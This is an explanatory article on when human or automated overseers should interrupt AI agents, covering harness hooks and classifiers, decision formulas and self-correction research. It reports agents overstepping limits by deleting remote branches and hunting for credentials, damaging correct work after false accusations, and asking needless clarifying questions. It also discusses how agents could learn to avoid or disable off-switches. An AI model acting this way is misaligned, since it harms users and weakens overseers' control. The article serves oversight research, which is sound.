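# When to interrupt an autonomous AI agent and when to let it correct itself

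## What an overseer can do when an agent seems to go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, having software carry it out, and reading the result. People use agents to work on code, websites, spreadsheets and databases, and a single attempt at a task, called a run, may take hundreds of steps. Agents often make mistakes, but they also often correct them. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in web and desktop tasks and found that the agents corrected 725 of them without help.

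An overseer watching a run must repeatedly decide whether to step in. The overseer may be a person or a monitor, a program that reads the run and flags problems. Stepping in may spoil a run that the agent would have corrected itself, but waiting may let the agent waste an hour or delete something that nobody can restore. Anything the overseer does to change a run is an intervention, and an intervention that stops the agent, temporarily or permanently, is an interruption.

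### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer. The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then generates either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user.

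The model only produces text. The harness carries out the actions the model requests, such as deleting a file or submitting a form, so an overseer can still block an action before the harness executes it. An overseer can also add text to the agent's growing prompt, and the model will read that text at later steps even if it is wrong.

In the notation of Duan and colleagues, step $t$ consists of the agent's reasoning $r_t$, its action $a_t$ and the observation $o_t$ that comes back. The agent then draws its next action from a probability distribution $\pi$ that depends on the goal $g$ and on the record of the run so far, $\tau_{\le t}$:

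$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$$

Language models usually choose their output by random sampling, so the same agent in the same situation may notice its mistake in one run and miss it in another. An overseer can therefore only estimate the agent's chance of recovering.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an overseer can intervene in this loop at several points. A user can attach small programs called "hooks" that run before a tool call, after it, or when the agent is about to end its turn. In one example from Anthropic's documentation, the model tries to delete a build folder, a short script finds the deletion command in the request and returns "deny", and Claude Code drops the call and sends the model the reason. A hook that runs after the call can scan a file the agent has just written, but it can't prevent the write. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*,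 a user can also type a correction while the agent is busy, and the model receives it as soon as the running tool calls finish.

An overseer who checks an action before it runs can judge it only from the request and what came earlier, while one who checks afterwards can see the result but can only repair it. This is presumably why Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends layered controls before actions, during execution and across steps, on the grounds that no single control catches everything.

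The number of these opportunities to intervene depends on the product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies agents by the user's role. A "collaborator" can take over the agent's work at any time. A "consultant" can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over. An "approver" mostly responds when the agent is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. The "observer" of a fully autonomous agent has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

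### An error in a search for a flight from Seattle

In one run that Duan and colleagues collected, an agent is searching for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types Seattle's airport code, "SEA", into it. It notices the mistake at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens Delta's site and resumes the search.

An *error* is a wrong step or a wrong state within a run, and here it begins at step 3, one step before the misplaced text appears. *Self-recovery* is the agent's repair of the error without outside help, and here it is complete at step 8. Duan and colleagues separately record when the agent notices the error, because an agent can recover from an error without ever acknowledging it. In their example, an agent flips back and forth between two product pages although it already has the facts it needs, then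 picks the right product. In their data, 172 of the 725 recoveries had no visible moment of recognition, so an overseer who waits for the agent to admit a mistake will misread a fair number of runs.

A *failure* is a run that ends without the task done. In the flight example, the agent corrected a slip by getting back to the right page, but the example doesn't show whether it finished the task. An agent can recover from every slip and still run out of steps, or it can leave a harmless slip uncorrected and finish.

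The *point of no return* is the step after which the agent has almost no chance of finishing the task by itself. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, turn this into something measurable. They reconstruct the state of the environment after a given step, let the agent carry on from there many times over, and count the successes. The result estimates the continuation value

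$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ \text{budget } B - t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $B$ is the number of steps the agent may take in all. They place the point of no return at the first step from which the upper confidence bound on $V$ stays at or below 0.15 until the end of the run. The threshold is a convention, and the answer holds only for one agent and one budget. With fifty steps in hand, the slip with the address bar is trivial. Had the run had a limit of eight steps, the same slip would have sunk it, because the agent would have arrived back at Delta's site with nothing left to spend.

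None of this is visible at step 4. The overseer sees three letters in the wrong box.

### What each response costs

An overseer can wait, advise the agent, block one action, roll the run back, restart it, pause it until a person responds, or stop it for good. These responses run roughly from mildest to strongest, though a pause that someone answers within seconds disrupts a run less than a restart does.

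While an overseer waits, the agent keeps acting and using time and computing. But waiting is the only choice the overseer can easily revise. Duan and colleagues treat it that way. After an error, their overseer chooses whether to wait or intervene, and chooses again as the record grows.

Advising the agent seems to take almost as little computation. The monitoring system in *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) adds a warning to the prompt when, for example, an agent has made fourteen exploratory moves in a row without progress, and tells it to stop and rethink. Each warning takes 50 to 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the agent may ignore it. The greater risk is that the agent follows wrong advice. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes 365 tasks in which an agent's work was correct and a later message blamed it for some fault. In one task,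 a manager blames a valid security certificate for a website problem. The agent finds no replacement, recognises that removing the certificate's entry will cut off encrypted access to the site, and removes it anyway. Of the 14 models tested, the worst did damage in 60% of runs after false accusations. This rate can't be applied to everyday warnings from a monitor, because Mao and colleagues designed the tasks so that the agent could not check the accusation, and the accusations came after the work was finished. Still, an overseer who is often mistaken cannot rely on the agent to tell good advice from bad.

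An overseer can block a single action and let the rest of the run continue. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a second model, called the classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether to allow riskier actions before the harness executes them. A denial goes back to the agent as the result of the call, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After a mistaken denial, the agent has to retry once and usually finds another way. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user. Checks also slow down harmless actions, so Anthropic allows file reads, and edits inside the project folder, without consulting the classifier.

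Rolling back returns the environment to an earlier saved state. It discards any good work done since then, and it is possible only if someone saved that state. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can restore earlier versions. Anthropic warns that these copies cover only file changes, not changes to databases, deployments or other remote systems.

Rolling back an agent's action can lower its success rate even when the rollback is technically perfect. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a small model predicted during a run whether the agent would fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded in 64% of tasks when left alone, about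 38% with rollbacks and 35 to 37% with warnings. Two other agents lost between zero and about seven percentage points under the same treatment, so the harm depends heavily on the agent.

A restart discards the whole run and begins again with the remaining budget. Shen and colleagues call the chance that this succeeds the restart value, and a restart makes sense only where it exceeds the continuation value. A restart would most likely not have helped on 28 of their 150 coding tasks, which their agent failed on all eight attempts. A restart also requires an environment that can be reset. This is easy in the isolated software containers that Shen and colleagues used, but restarting an agent does not undo an email it has already sent to a customer.

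Pausing the agent so that a person can decide should, in principle, lead to better judgement, but it takes the person's time and leaves the agent idle. In Claude Code, pressing Escape stops the running tool call, and the agent waits for instructions. The harness can also pause on its own to ask for approval, but the number of prompts becomes a problem. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of them and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop looking closely. The 93% figure alone does not establish fatigue, since most of the actions may have deserved approval. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Claude Code now uses the classifier by default.

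Stopping an agent permanently gives up any remaining chance of success, which can be large. *Your Agent Has a Genome* describes a system that included a rule to end long runs, on the assumption that length meant trouble. The rule was switched off when deployment data showed that tasks of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time. Stopping can also leave work half done, and a partly converted database may be in a worse state than if the agent had never started or had been allowed to finish.

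### Two reasons to interrupt

An overseer may want to interrupt an agent because the task is failing or because the next action may do harm. Evidence that agents often correct themselves has very different implications for these two cases.

In the flight search at step 4, the agent has bought nothing and changed nothing on Delta's side. If it recovers from slips like this nine times in ten, waiting is usually better than interrupting, because the only risk is an unfinished search and a wasted run.

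In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal log of incidents, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a code project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those whose names fitted a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Even if this agent has the same nine-in-ten chance of noticing its mistake one step later, the branches are gone by then, along with any work that nobody had kept elsewhere. Apologising and behaving well for the rest of the run would not restore them.

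An agent can also cause harm while on course to complete its task. In another incident from the log, an agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A monitor that predicts only task success would probably not have flagged the search, since one of those tokens might well have let the agent finish the job. But the agent was looking for credentials that nobody had given it for this purpose. Conversely, a hopeless run in a sealed test environment can use up its budget without harming anyone.

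Partnership on AI ties the need for real-time controls to the stakes of an action, how reversible it is, and the agent's tools and memory. An overseer who is worried about the task can often watch for another step or two, but one who is worried about an irreversible action has to intervene before the harness executes it. Blocking that action alone may be enough.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but it sets no test for when they should do so (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended to 27 July 2026). These obligations do not apply yet. The European Parliament adopted amendments to postpone them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the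 high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

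## Decision rules: when stopping is worth more than waiting

Article 14 requires a way to stop the system but lets the overseer decide when to use it. Fairly simple arithmetic settles part of that decision. The overseer can compare the runs an intervention rescues with the runs it spoils, compare continuing with starting over, or weigh a possible harm against the drawbacks of pausing. Each comparison gives a rule, but only the last accounts for anything besides finishing the task.

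### Runs rescued and runs spoiled

Suppose a developer has a monitor that interrupts an agent whenever it predicts failure, and wants to know whether to switch it on. Vasudev and colleagues run the same tasks twice, once with the agent alone and once with the monitor attached. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone. The *recovery rate* $r$ is the share of those failures that turn into successes when the monitor is on. The *disruption rate* $d$ is the share of the agent's successes that turn into failures. Out of all tasks, the monitor then gains $p \cdot r$ and loses $(1-p) \cdot d$, so the success rate changes by

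$$\Delta = p \cdot r - (1-p) \cdot d .$$

This is positive when $p(r+d) > d$, or

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d} .$$

The agent has to fail often enough for the rescues to outnumber the spoiled runs.

In a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the small open model Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The recovery rate was about 0.12 and the disruption rate about 0.56, so the agent's failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The formula gives a gain of 0.107 − 0.062, or about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had failed only 43% of its tasks, interrupting it at the same recovery and disruption rates would have lowered its success rate by about 27 points.

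The 43% is this model's failure rate on HotPotQA questions, but the loss there was far smaller because $r$ and $d$ changed with the tasks. In one batch of 100 questions, the model working alone failed 42. The monitor rescued 7 of these and spoiled 11 of the other 58, so $r$ was about 0.17, $d$ was about 0.19 and the net loss was four questions. A developer therefore can't measure the rates on household chores and apply them to research questions. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks in the domain where the agent will work.

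The pilot was small, so its numbers are rough. The ALFWorld figures are consistent with 150 runs (three per task) and only 16 successes, nine of which the monitor turned into failures. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters, which puts the threshold between 73% and 87%. The agent's 89% failure rate is just above the upper figure. In the later evaluation on 202 tasks, the agent failed 94% of the time. The pilot's rates correctly predict a gain there, but they put it at eight points, while the four versions of the intervention gained between one and three.

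Vasudev and colleagues use the ratio $d/r$ in two senses. When they explain the ALFWorld gains by $d/r < 1$, they mean that the monitor spoiled fewer runs than it rescued (9 against 16, on the reconstruction above), so the ratio compares counts. When they advise against intervening if $d/r > 1$, they mean a ratio of rates, since they derive from it that the threshold exceeds 50%. The ratio of rates in the ALFWorld pilot is 4.7, so a developer who followed this advice would have rejected an intervention that helped. Comparing $p$ with the threshold is safer than using the ratio.

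Both $r$ and $d$ include random variation as well as the monitor's effects. Because of random sampling, some tasks will flip between success and failure on a second attempt even if the monitor does nothing. Suppose an agent has a 57% chance of success on every task, independently on each attempt. With a monitor that never acts, 57% of its failures "recover" and 43% of its successes are "disrupted". The threshold is then 43%, which equals the agent's failure rate, so the net change is zero. The difference between gains and losses is therefore meaningful, but a high disruption rate alone may be partly noise.

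The formula also sets an upper limit on the gain from better prediction. A perfect monitor would leave every successful run alone, so $d$ would be zero and the gain would be $p \cdot r$. With a failure rate of 43% and a recovery rate of 0.12, that is about five percentage points. To gain more, the developer needs an intervention that recovers more of the failing runs. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes monitors that accumulate evidence step by step and trigger an action, such as ending the run or passing it to a stronger model, with statistical limits on false interventions. These limits apply only to when the monitor triggers the action. The paper leaves the action's effect on the rest of the run to the application, so its guarantees don't raise $r$.

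Above all, the rule judges a whole policy by its average. It can tell a developer whether to deploy a monitor, but it can't tell an overseer whether to step in now. For that, one needs to compare the available actions from the present state of the run, as Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, do. They write $Q_a(h)$ for the expected utility of taking action $a$ after history $h$, costs included, and define the advantage of an intervention $i$ as

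$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h) .$$

If the only choice is between continuing and intervening, the overseer should intervene when this is positive. If quitting is possible too, the overseer should take the action with the highest $Q$.

The risk of failure isn't enough to decide between handing a run over to an expert and quitting. In an invented example, two runs are each 82% likely to fail. Success is worth 1 and quitting is worth 0, while continuing subtracts 0.25 and a handover subtracts 0.30. Continuing is then worth −0.07 in both runs. In the first, the expert has a 90% chance of success, so a handover is worth 0.60. In the second, the agent has already ruined the task and the expert has only a 5% chance, so a handover is worth −0.25. The overseer should hand over the first run and quit the second, but a monitor that predicts failure gives both the same score. Both situations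 were common in the ALFWorld runs that Zhang and colleagues examined. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Adjusting the scores to match actual failure rates doesn't separate the two groups, because the usual correction rescales the scores without changing their order.

### Carrying on or starting over

For restarts, the comparison is between the continuation value $V(h_t)$ and the restart value, which Shen and colleagues define for a task $x$ and the $b$ steps that are left:

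$$R(x, b) = \Pr(\text{success within } b \text{ steps} \mid \text{fresh start}), \qquad b = B - t .$$

A restart gains $R$ and gives up $V$. The overseer should therefore restart at the first step where

$$R(x, B-t) - V(h_t) \ge \mu ,$$

with a margin $\mu$ to guard against restarting for a negligible or imaginary gain. Shen and colleagues set it at 0.10. They estimate $R$ from earlier runs of the same task, by counting how many succeeded within $b$ steps.

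Say the budget is 100 steps and eight earlier runs are on record. Three failed, and five succeeded after 30, 42, 55, 70 and 88 steps. The table uses invented figures to track a new run that is going badly.

| Step | Steps left | Restart value | Continuation value | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4/8 = 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 | Continue |
| 40 | 60 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.150 | 0.225 | Restart |
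| 65 | 35 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.075 | Do not restart |

At step 20 the run is already behind a typical one (five of the eight earlier runs went on to succeed, or 0.625), but a restart would add only 0.050 to the chance of success, less than the margin of 0.10. At step 40 the run has gone wrong and there is still time for a fresh attempt. By step 65 the run will almost certainly fail, and so would a restart. An overseer who waits for proof of failure may get it only when it is too late for a restart to help. If steps cost money, stopping at step 65 is probably the sensible choice.

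The restart rule agrees with the formula for recoveries and disruptions. Suppose an overseer restarts every run of a task at step $t$, without looking. A share $R$ of the runs that would have failed now succeeds, and a share $1-R$ of the runs that would have succeeded now fails. Substituting these for $r$ and $d$ gives

$$p \cdot R - (1-p)(1-R) = R - (1-p) ,$$

and $1-p$ is the average continuation value. Restarting blindly therefore pays only if a fresh run beats the average run in progress. An overseer does better by picking out the runs that are below average, which requires some estimate of $V$ for each.

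That estimate is hard to make during live work with a customer's database, because no one can replay the run many times. Shen and colleagues also assume that their value-based policy never restarts a run that was going to succeed. A live overseer working from a prediction would restart some of those runs, with the loss given by the formula above. Both values come from one agent with one budget, and neither accounts for the extra steps or anything the agent did to the outside world before the restart.

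Even with good data, the rule tends to be a little optimistic. With eight earlier runs and a true restart value of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, which is larger than the margin. An overseer who looks for the first step with a big enough difference will sometimes pick one where the difference is large only by chance. When Shen and colleagues ran real restarts, 39% succeeded, which was below the predicted 45% but still better than continuing.

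### A small chance of a large loss

An agent's next action may do damage whether or not the task is going well. Let $q$ be the probability that the action does harm, $L$ the loss if it does, and $c$ the cost of interrupting, including the person's time and the delay. Letting the action run costs $q \cdot L$ on average. Stopping it costs $c$. The overseer should block the action when

$$q \cdot L > c , \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{c}{L} .$$

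Suppose an agent is about to delete some data, there is a 2% chance that someone still needs it, and pausing to check would cost $20 of an engineer's time. If there is no other copy and losing the data would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000, so the overseer should stop the deletion. If there is a backup that would cost $50 to restore, the expected loss is $1, so the agent may go ahead. A pause is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.04% without a backup, or above 40% with one.

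When each pause has a 2% chance of preventing a 50,000-dollar loss, fifty pauses cost 1,000 dollars and prevent one such loss on average. Pausing is therefore worthwhile even though 49 of every 50 pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary, and the number of false alarms is a poor measure of the overseer's competence. The calculation is different for failing tasks, where spoiling a success loses as much as rescuing a failure gains.

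A monitor might tell a 2% risk from a 20% risk, but probably no monitor can reliably tell 0.02% from 0.06%, which fall on either side of the 0.04% break-even risk. When the possible loss is very large, the overseer may do better to decide by the kind of action and pause the agent before, say, every deletion on a shared server. The overseer then mainly needs to estimate $L$, which depends on backups and permissions they can check in advance.

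The rule assumes that the reviewer will recognise every harmful action. If the reviewer catches only a share $k$ of them, a pause prevents an expected loss of $k \cdot q \cdot L$. With $k$ at one in ten, the deletion without a backup is still worth pausing, since the pause prevents an expected loss of 100 dollars and costs 20. But $k$ probably falls as pauses become more frequent and approval fatigue sets in, so each extra pause makes the others less useful. The rule leaves out this effect because it treats each action separately.

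It also leaves out how small risks add up. If an agent takes 35 actions with an independent 2% risk each, the chance that at least one does harm is about 51%. Real risks are seldom independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent's errors are correlated because each step builds on the agent's earlier output. Accurate estimates for each step are therefore not enough to give an accurate estimate for the whole run. If the agent has misunderstood which server it is working on, all 35 actions may be wrong.

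### When another observation is worth having

An overseer who is unsure whether to interrupt an agent will want to see one more step. Whether waiting is wise depends on what the overseer can still do after that step. Economists faced the same problem in land use, where cutting down a forest can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed this decision under uncertainty in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and their result is now called option value, or quasi-option value.

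Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. An owner can develop the land now or leave it. At the start of the second period the owner learns $\theta$, the true benefits of developing and preserving. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the benefits in each period, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land. Leaving the land alone at first is worth

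$$B_1(0) + E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\ B_2(1,\theta)\}\big] ,$$

because the owner can choose after learning. Developing at once is worth

$$B_1(1) + E\big[B_2(1,\theta)\big] .$$

The maximum has disappeared from the second expression, since there is nothing left to choose. The option value is the difference between choosing after the news and choosing before it:

$$E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta), B_2(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\ E[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\} .$$

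The value of learning the facts is never negative, because someone can always ignore what they learn and do what they would have done anyway. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

Suppose the correct deletion in the previous example is worth 100 dollars to the user, an invented figure. Without a backup, letting the deletion run is worth 98 − 1,000, or −902 dollars, and refusing it is worth zero. Holding it until someone finds out for certain whether it is correct is worth 98 dollars before paying for the check. The option value is therefore 98 dollars, which easily justifies a 20-dollar check. With a backup, a mistake costs only 50 dollars to repair, so letting the deletion run is worth 97 dollars. Finding out first would raise that to 98, so the option value is only one dollar, less than the price of the check.

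"Waiting" means something different here than in the economic argument, where an owner who waits leaves the forest standing. An overseer who waits usually lets the agent carry on, and if the agent's next action is irreversible, that is equivalent to felling the trees. Another observation is useful only while someone can still prevent or undo the damage. Learning after a permanent deletion that it was a mistake changes nothing. The argument therefore favours pausing the agent before an irreversible action, but gives little reason to pause it before one that is easy to undo.

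However, Fisher notes that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision maker doesn't learn by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assume the information arrives with time, independently of the development. This assumption often fails for agents, because a paused agent reveals nothing new about its mistake unless somebody asks the user, lists the files or does a trial run. An agent that runs a test may find its own error from the result, which it would never see if the overseer stopped it first. When a step is reversible, letting the agent act can be the easiest way to learn whether it is wrong.

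Waiting may also make the harm worse. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives global warming as a case where postponing a decision saves money that might be wasted but lets the damage grow. Similarly, if an agent is halfway through sending a faulty email to 10,000 customers, more of them receive it while the overseer watches, so the overseer should stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

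### Overseers who make mistakes

The option-value example assumed that the check gives the right answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when the person with the switch may be wrong. It takes the perspective of a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is.

The robot has an action in mind, worth $U$ to the human. It can take the action at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the off switch. With $\pi(U)$ as the probability that the human allows an action of value $U$, the robot's incentive to wait is

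$$\Delta = E[\pi(U) \cdot U] - \max\{E[U],\ 0\} .$$

A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive. Waiting for the human's decision is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. As with option value, the decision gives the robot information, which can't lower expected utility if the wait itself does no harm.

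Now let the human err. In another invented example, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, so acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4. A perfect overseer would raise this to 8. An overseer who makes the wrong choice with probability $e$ in either case yields

$$8(1-e) - 4e = 8 - 12e ,$$

which beats 4 only if $e$ is below one third. If the action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5, deferring is worth $9.5 - 10.5e$, and the overseer may be wrong less than 10% of the time. The more reliable the agent, the better the overseer has to be to add anything. This resembles the result for recoveries and disruptions, where an agent that usually succeeds gives an imperfect monitor few failures to rescue and many successes to spoil.

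Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C) .$$

Here $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The term $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. The other term is the benefit of being overruled by someone who knows better. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with $\pi'$, which measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later removed the assumptions about the normal distribution and the particular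 pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

Having a poor overseer doesn't justify an agent in bypassing that overseer, because $\Delta$ rests on the agent's own belief about the value of its action, and an agent that is confidently wrong will calculate that it should ignore everyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while one with too little confidence will be ineffective. The game also has only one round, and the human is the only source of information about what is valuable. If there were other sources, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. For today's agents, asking a person for approval improves decisions only if that person's errors are rare enough for the case in hand, and a person who can't understand the action may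 be no better an overseer than the toddler.

### Agents that learn from being stopped

These rules all assume that an interruption affects only one run. If the agent is still learning, an interruption may also change how it behaves in later runs. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a human has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Fetching a box from outside is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. The same process could teach an agent to disable the button that interrupts it.

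Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns the behaviour that would be best if no one ever interrupted it again. Whether it does so depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, scores an action by its reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') .$$

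This score doesn't depend on what the agent actually does next, so an interruption doesn't affect it. A related method called Sarsa uses the action the agent took, so if a human forced that action, the agent treats the interruption as part of the task. A small change fixes this. When updating its scores, Sarsa should use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

An agent that is stopped every time it nears a certain situation can't learn what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs therefore require that interruptions sometimes fail to take effect during learning, with the probability of taking effect rising towards one. This is hard to accept for an irreversible action, since the overseer needs the stop to work the first time. Their paper also leaves it unclear whether all learning methods can be made safely interruptible. Their example is policy search,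 which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly and includes the usual reinforcement learning of language models.

They also assume that the human has given the robot the correct reward. An interruption because of rain then contains no information about the task, so the robot should learn nothing from it. In the off-switch game, the robot doesn't know what the human wants, and being switched off is evidence that its plan was bad. Either view can be right, depending on why the overseer stepped in. If someone pauses an agent to free up a server, it should carry on as before next time, but if someone stops it because it was deleting the wrong files, it should change its behavior.

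*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) argues that interventions are worth learning from. Its main example is an agent that asks "Which draft do you mean?" when the context already gives the answer. The models in the study asked such needless questions on 82 to 93% of unambiguous requests. A rule-based stand-in for a human supervisor marks each point where it had to step in, and these marks help locate and change the computation responsible. The paper measures success by how much the overseer's total effort falls, including both watching and intervening. An agent whose failures merely became harder to notice would also score well, so the paper also reports how many failures a fully attentive overseer would find.

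## Controlled tests of whether language models correct their own mistakes

An overseer who applies these rules needs to know how likely an agent is to fix an error without help. The most direct test is to give a model a wrong answer, either its own or one an experimenter planted, and see whether it reaches the right one. Most such tests use a single question and no tools. They measure *self-correction*, a model's general ability to repair its mistakes, and are weaker evidence of how an agent behaves two hundred steps into a task.

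### Asking a model to check its own answer

By 2023 several research groups had reported that language models gave better answers after reviewing their first attempt. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of these experiments. In these experiments, the model answers a question, writes a critique of its answer, and then answers again with access to the critique.

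Earlier studies had used an answer key to stop this procedure as soon as the answer was correct. With the key, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, and its score fell to 38.1% after one review. GPT-4's score on a sample of school maths problems also fell, from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two.

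The answer key prevents the model from revising correct answers, but it also reveals that any answer still under review is wrong. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that guessed randomly among the options it had not tried would fix half of its errors in two attempts and reach about 88% accuracy. Guessing could therefore account for nearly all of the reported gain, even if the model had no ability to find mistakes.

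GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the maths problems after reviewing its work. When a revision changed whether an answer was correct, it more often made a correct answer wrong than a wrong answer correct. Like any other intervention, a review therefore has a recovery rate (how often it fixes wrong answers) and a disruption rate (how often it spoils correct ones). Using the answer key reduces the disruption rate to zero.

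Some other gains from self-correction came from poor instructions for the first attempt. On a task where the model had to write text containing certain words, an earlier self-correction method had raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues moved the missing instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

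*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field up to May 2024 and found the same two faults in several well-known papers. It found no major study showing, under fair conditions, that a model could improve its answers to general tasks using only its own feedback. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

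### Finding an error and fixing it

According to Kamoi and colleagues, models could usually revise an answer well once they had reliable feedback, but they were bad at producing that feedback. A model can sometimes fix an error without finding it first. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a version of Claude detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% when it tried again, and 60.8% with several rounds of reflection. The model probably solved the problem afresh and happened to avoid the mistake. When it first had to say where it thought the error was, its correction rate fell to 12.8%, perhaps because it guessed wrong and then changed the wrong part.

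These percentages count only answers that were initially wrong. Solving a problem again can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so the percentages don't show that telling an agent to "try again" is safe. The most accurate of the same paper's three models, at 94%, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. The paper describes this as a paradox, but a low correction rate is to be expected because the questions that such an accurate model gets wrong are mostly hard.

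In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own answers, kept those they thought correct and reworked the rest. Their judgements were right 70 to 87% of the time, and the procedure fixed more answers than it broke. However, the models became worse at recognising correct answers from round to round. This is probably because correct answers that the model recognises are not checked again, so the correct answers that remain are ones it has already misjudged.

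Outside feedback helps because it adds information the model lacked. A code interpreter shows which line crashed, and a search engine can find a page that contradicts a claim. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that self-correction works with such tools when they are reliable, though some experiments had unfairly withheld the tool during the first attempt.

Diagnosis is still harder than repair for much newer models. In *LEAF* (2026), language models controlled robots on tasks with hidden causes of failure. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 recovered more often when they received a measurement of the error, and they could generally make the repair once they knew the cause. GPT-6 Astra kept hold of an object on only 40% of first grasps, but it matched Opus 5.5 on the first attempt at the whole task because it fixed its own slips twice as often. A dropped object is a fairly clear signal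 of an error, and an agent has much less information when the cause of a failure is hidden.

### A model's own text and its own history

A model may overlook a mistake in its own text that it would catch in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error in two places. In one condition the user's message contained it, for instance the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the claim appeared as the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

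$$1 - \frac{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's text})}{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{same error in the user's text})} .$$

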